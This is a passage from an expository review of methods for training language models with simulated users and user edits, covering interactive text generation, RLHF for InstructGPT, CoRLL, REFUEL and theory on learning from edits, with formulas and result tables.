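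Much of this gap seems to come from simulators being too helpful. They tend to give all the details at the start and rarely get annoyed when the agent makes a mistake. The simulated user of 2023 can't give everything at the start because it has an edit budget, but it is still extremely cooperative, since every edit it makes is a correct step towards a fixed goal. But it ignored "Boeing", which a person would have fixed, so it may be harder to work with than a person in some respects. Zhou and colleagues' results can't settle which of these matters more for text editing, and they warn that the results may not extend beyond customer service.

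In the closest parallel, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another had been fine-tuned on messages that real people sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

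Testing the role-play-trained assistant only with its own simulator would have hidden this failure, because it scored 88.5 out of 100 there, almost the same as the other assistant's 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5. Faltings and colleagues tested their agents only with versions of the program that had trained them, so their experiments couldn't have revealed this kind of problem.

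DAgger doesn't protect against it either. It prepares the agent for its own mistakes, but every draft in training also contains edits by the same program. A person who edits differently will produce drafts the agent has never seen, and more training with the program won't change that. Suh and colleagues found a similar effect in conversation. When they tested an assistant trained with role-play against the fine-tuned simulator, it fell further behind with each turn.

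Suh and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which a more realistic user in training made the agent worse, but the two groups defined realism differently. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to what people wrote, while Faltings and colleagues added rules they thought people would follow, which mainly removed informative edits. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence against training with a user modeled on real editing sessions.

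Building such a user is difficult, at least in conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that language models instructed to act as users stick to the task but don't sound like people, while models fine-tuned on human messages sound natural but drift off task. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of what the user wanted, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and passed as human on at least one of three detectors of artificial text. The best earlier simulator, a fine-tuned model from Suh and colleagues, produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. A new one, trained both to stay on task and to sound natural, reached 46.2%. The 2023 editing program stays on task because it takes every word from the goal text, but Faltings and colleagues never tested whether its edits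 would pass for a person's.

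## How learning from simulated edits compares with learning from human feedback

Methods that train models on users' feedback differ in three ways that are easy to mix up. The feedback can be an edit, a preference between two texts or a message in a conversation. It can change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and so its later behavior, or only the next draft. During training, the learner may see the whole text the user wanted, or only find out that one text is better than another.

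In interactive text generation, users give feedback by editing words, and these edits affect only the next draft. The agent's weights stay fixed during use, so after four rounds of edits to a text about the Large Hadron Collider, it starts the next session exactly as it started the last one. Training does change the weights, but the agent then learns from far more than edits, because the loss rewards it for writing the goal text itself.

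### Is RLHF offline?

Faltings and colleagues argue that RLHF captures only some of the benefit of training a model together with its users. They describe RLHF as "more akin to offline RL", meaning reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, where the model can't try new actions. They write that their own method has "an actual environment representative of the end-user experience".

Their example of RLHF is how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors helped write example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered prompts from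 a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The human feedback here can fairly be called "offline", because the contractors made most of their comparisons before the last step, on answers from models that had only been through the first step. Ouyang and colleagues note that it is possible to keep alternating between collecting comparisons and training, but only some of their comparisons used answers from models trained with PPO.

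In learning from human feedback, PPO trains the model on answers it has just written, much as DAgger trains the agent on drafts it has just helped to produce. Both methods also rely on a fixed stock of human data, which for the 2023 method is a million news sentences. People finish their work before the training loop starts, and a program then responds to whatever the model writes.

In this form of RLHF, the exchange ends once the model has answered and received a score, so the model never has to deal with a user's reaction to its answer. The term "single-turn" would have been easier to defend than the one Faltings and colleagues used.

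"Interactive Text Generation" presented learning from simulated edits and learning from human feedback as complementary, and suggested fine-tuning very large models such as GPT-3 with a user or a simulated user in the loop.

### Would interaction make text more factual or safer?

In their ethics statement, Faltings and colleagues suggest that interaction with a user can make text more factual and help make it safer. They also warn that their models can produce false, biased or offensive text, and recommend the usual safeguards before showing the output to real users.

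They tested neither suggestion, and their metrics measure only how close a draft is to its goal. Interaction could well improve accuracy when users know the facts and use their edits to correct them, but in the spacecraft session the invented role for Boeing was still there at the end. The case for safety looks weaker, because an agent that gets better at inferring what its user wants will also get better at it when the user wants something harmful.

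Ouyang and colleagues measured fabrication, toxicity and bias in InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

### When an edit is only an improvement

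Training on the goal text requires having it, and real users rarely provide it. A writing assistant gets the text as the user left it, and people often fix the worst problems and move on. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes only that the edited text is better than the original draft. Thorsten Joachims, one of the paper's four authors, developed this idea with Shivaswamy in 2012 for much simpler linear models.

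Let $R^*(x, y)$ be the value to the user of the text $y$ as a response to the prompt $x$. The learner never sees this number. If $y$ is the draft, $\bar{y}$ the edited text and $y^*$ the best possible text, the feedback is **α-informative** when

$$R^*(x,\bar{y}) - R^*(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[R^*(x,y^*) - R^*(x,y)\big],$$

with $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1. In words, the edit has to close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft and the best text. If the draft is worth 2 and the best text 10, then $\alpha = 0.25$ requires an edited text worth at least 4. Some edits will miss this mark or make the text worse, so a noisy version of the definition allows each edit a shortfall, which the theory calls slack.

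Tucker and colleagues then bound the regret, which is the average gap between the best text and the learner's draft. The regret is at most the learner's average loss on the pairs of draft and edited text, plus the average slack, all divided by $\alpha$. If every edit closes at least a quarter of the gap ($\alpha = 0.25$), the gap can't be more than four times the improvement. So once users can barely improve the drafts, the drafts must be close to the best text. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the factor is twenty instead of four, and the bound is much weaker.

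For linear models, the average loss provably shrinks towards zero as edits accumulate. Nobody has a comparable proof for large neural networks, so for language models the bound is mostly a guide to designing the algorithm. That algorithm, CoRLL, repeats four steps:

1. Sample $k$ responses to a prompt from the current model, and show the user the one that the model itself scores highest.
2. Receive the edited text.
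3. Store the pair, with the edited text marked as the better one.
4. Update the model on the stored pairs.

The update uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. It maximizes

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\bar{y}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\bar{y}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (unrelated to the expert's share in DAgger). The model raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft, compared with what the frozen copy would have given them.

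In ordinary RLHF, the model usually writes both of the texts being compared. In interactive text generation, the simulated user writes one of them and can show the model something it wouldn't have come up with.

The simulated edits from 2023 would make bad training data for CoRLL. In the collider session, the simulated user changed "is located in the Atlantic" to "is located in two-year shutdown". The edit brings the text closer to the target word for word but makes the sentence worse. The 2023 agent uses the edit as a hint and repairs the sentence, whereas CoRLL would learn to prefer the edited version, so it needs users who leave the text in a state they could send.

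### How well CoRLL worked

Tucker and colleagues considered real users too expensive for their experiments, so they simulated theirs too. An expert model, trained on existing human preference data, wrote five alternatives to each draft. To keep the feedback weak, the simulator returned the worst alternative that still beat the draft. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary preference pairs, in which the learner wrote both texts and the expert's reward function picked the better one.

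GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the base model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model trained with CoRLL won 67% of the time and the model trained on ordinary pairs won 56%. On an assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%.

However, the two kinds of pair don't carry the same amount of information. CoRLL's learner sees samples of a better writer's work, while the other learner only finds out which of its own two texts is better. According to the CoRLL paper, the choice between them rarely comes up in practice, since users make edits as they work and comparisons require someone to do the labelling. In a smaller test on movie reviews that varied the quality of the feedback, CoRLL with the weakest feedback was only competitive with ordinary pairs.

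The learner also improved in a variant with smaller edits, where the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary. A person would be more likely to fix the worst five tokens than the last five, so the learner might improve more from human edits of that size.

CoRLL also worked when many of the labels were wrong. As the learner improved, the expert more often failed to beat the learner's draft. In the noisy runs, the simulator then returned the expert's best attempt anyway and marked it as an improvement. The share of wrong labels rose above 35% for summaries and above 45% for the assistant, but the final win rates were still 67% and 59%.

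These errors were mild, though. The simulator always picked the best of the failed attempts, so its choice was probably often only a little worse than the draft. A real user can do more damage, for instance by deleting a correct fact. The experiments don't cover such edits, which in the theory have a large slack and loosen the bound accordingly.

### REFUEL and longer conversations

CoRLL learns from one draft and one edit at a time. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), whose seven authors include Brantley, addresses the case where the user keeps responding. Its method, REFUEL, applies RLHF to multi-turn conversations.

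The usual shortcut is to train the model only on the last reply in recorded conversations. The earlier replies come from another model, so the model being trained never learns to continue from its own. Gao and colleagues compare this to the problem Ross and colleagues described in 2011 with training a model to copy a recorded expert.

REFUEL has the model practice on its own conversations:

1. Start from a prompt, and pick at random a length of up to five turns and one turn $h$ within it.
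2. Let the model talk to a simulated user until the end. The user is Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model acting as a person.
3. Go back to turn $h$, have the model write a different reply, and continue to the end again.
4. Have a reward model score both complete conversations.
5. Adjust the model's preference between the two replies to match the difference in scores.

If $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $s$ is the conversation before them, and $r$ and $r'$ are the final scores, the new policy should satisfy

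$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)} = \eta\,(r - r').$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the change. With $\eta = 1$ and scores 0.5 apart, the odds of the better reply over the other should rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Luck in later turns affects any one pair of scores but averages out over many pairs. REFUEL therefore doesn't need the second large network that most multi-turn methods need to estimate how good each turn is.

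Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way. GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the untrained model on 500 test prompts. After two rounds of training, REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6% over five turns, and the best competing training method reached 54.2%.

The paper claims that this 8-billion-parameter model beats Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. The claim holds for the fourth and fifth turns, the last two, where REFUEL had win rates of 57.2% and 58.6%. The larger model's win rate fell from 70.4% at the first turn to 53.0% at the fourth and 55.4% at the fifth, but its average of 61.2% was still higher than REFUEL's. With 500 prompts, gaps of three or four points could be chance, and REFUEL had trained with the same simulated user used in the test.

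A less prominent comparison is better evidence for the central idea. The researchers trained the model with three older algorithms, each time only on the last reply in a conversation. The earlier turns were either recorded or came from the model's own exchange with the simulated user. Using the model's own turns raised the average win rate from 44.3% to 48.0% with one algorithm, from 51.6% to 53.7% with another, and from 51.5% to 54.2% with the third.

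Some of that gain could come from the model adapting to the simulated user. But Gao and colleagues also ran a version without one, in which the questions came from existing datasets regardless of the model's replies. Training on the model's own turns still helped there, by about half a point on one dataset and three points on the other, which supports the principle behind DAgger. REFUEL did best on both datasets, with win rates of 82.8% and 79.6%.

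REFUEL's learner gets much less guidance than the 2023 agent because a score only ranks what the model has already tried, whereas the goal text shows the agent exactly what to write. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations its own training covers well, but acknowledge that one shouldn't expect it to match the best possible policy. They also didn't test it with people, which matters because Suh and colleagues later found that training with a role-playing language model brought no benefit with real users.

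### Three ways to use an edit

When a user edits a model's draft of an email, a developer can train the model to copy the edited version, to prefer it to the draft, or to avoid drafts that need many changes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, work out when each is the best choice. They write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, but Tucker and colleagues' regret bound is an earlier example.

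In their setting, a developer has a log of prompts, a deployed model's drafts and the users' edited versions. The developer trains the model on this log, and the model then serves users again, with a penalty for every change they make. The aim is to keep the total penalty low.

The analysis assumes that the more the ideal policy favors one text over another, the more likely users are to edit towards it than away from it. It also assumes that a user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best text in one pass. One pass of editing then leaves at most $1-\gamma$ of the distance between the model's output and the ideal, or 80% if $\gamma = 0.2$.

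More data helps a model imitate edited texts more closely, but the model also learns to reproduce any faults that users left uncorrected. Learning from preferences avoids this problem if the log of edits covers enough different kinds of text. Learning from the amount of editing works best when that amount follows a simple pattern and the original model sometimes produces good text already.

Misra and colleagues tested copying and preferences on summaries and emails, and left out the cost method because it was hard to implement. Their users were simulated as well. A language model edited each draft to fit a hidden list of wishes, such as "second person narrative". Thorough users applied the whole list and partial users only some of it. The test always used thorough users. The cost was the number of word edits divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

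| Training method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, copying did worse when the log came from partial users, and preference training then did better. But the theory doesn't explain why preference training on summaries from thorough users was worse than no training at all. Models trained on preferences reportedly tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may be part of the reason.

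Doing both at once was by far the best choice for summaries, but it brought no gain for emails from partial users. The researchers therefore also tried keeping several trained models and choosing among them during use, based on how much users edited. This was not the best option in any of the four settings. At worst, it trailed the best method by 0.159, compared with 0.161 for doing both at once, so the worst-case advantage they claim for it is negligible here.

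The 2023 method copies a simulated user, which is a natural choice because that user always supplies the finished text. The same loss would be risky with logs from real users. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documentation, found evidence against treating every edit as a correct answer, even when the editor is a clinician. It also criticizes the email and summary tasks that Misra and colleagues used, because the tasks' simulated edits aren't based on how people really edit.

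The table below compares the four training methods. For REFUEL, the user's messages shape the next reply, while the scores change the weights.

| Method | Form of the feedback | What it changes | What the learner is shown in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive text generation | Word edits | The next draft | The full goal text |
| RLHF, as for InstructGPT | Rankings of answers | The weights | A score for each answer |
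| CoRLL | An edited draft | The weights | The edited text, marked as better than the draft |
| REFUEL | Messages, then a score | The next reply, then the weights | Which of two conversations scored higher, and by how much |
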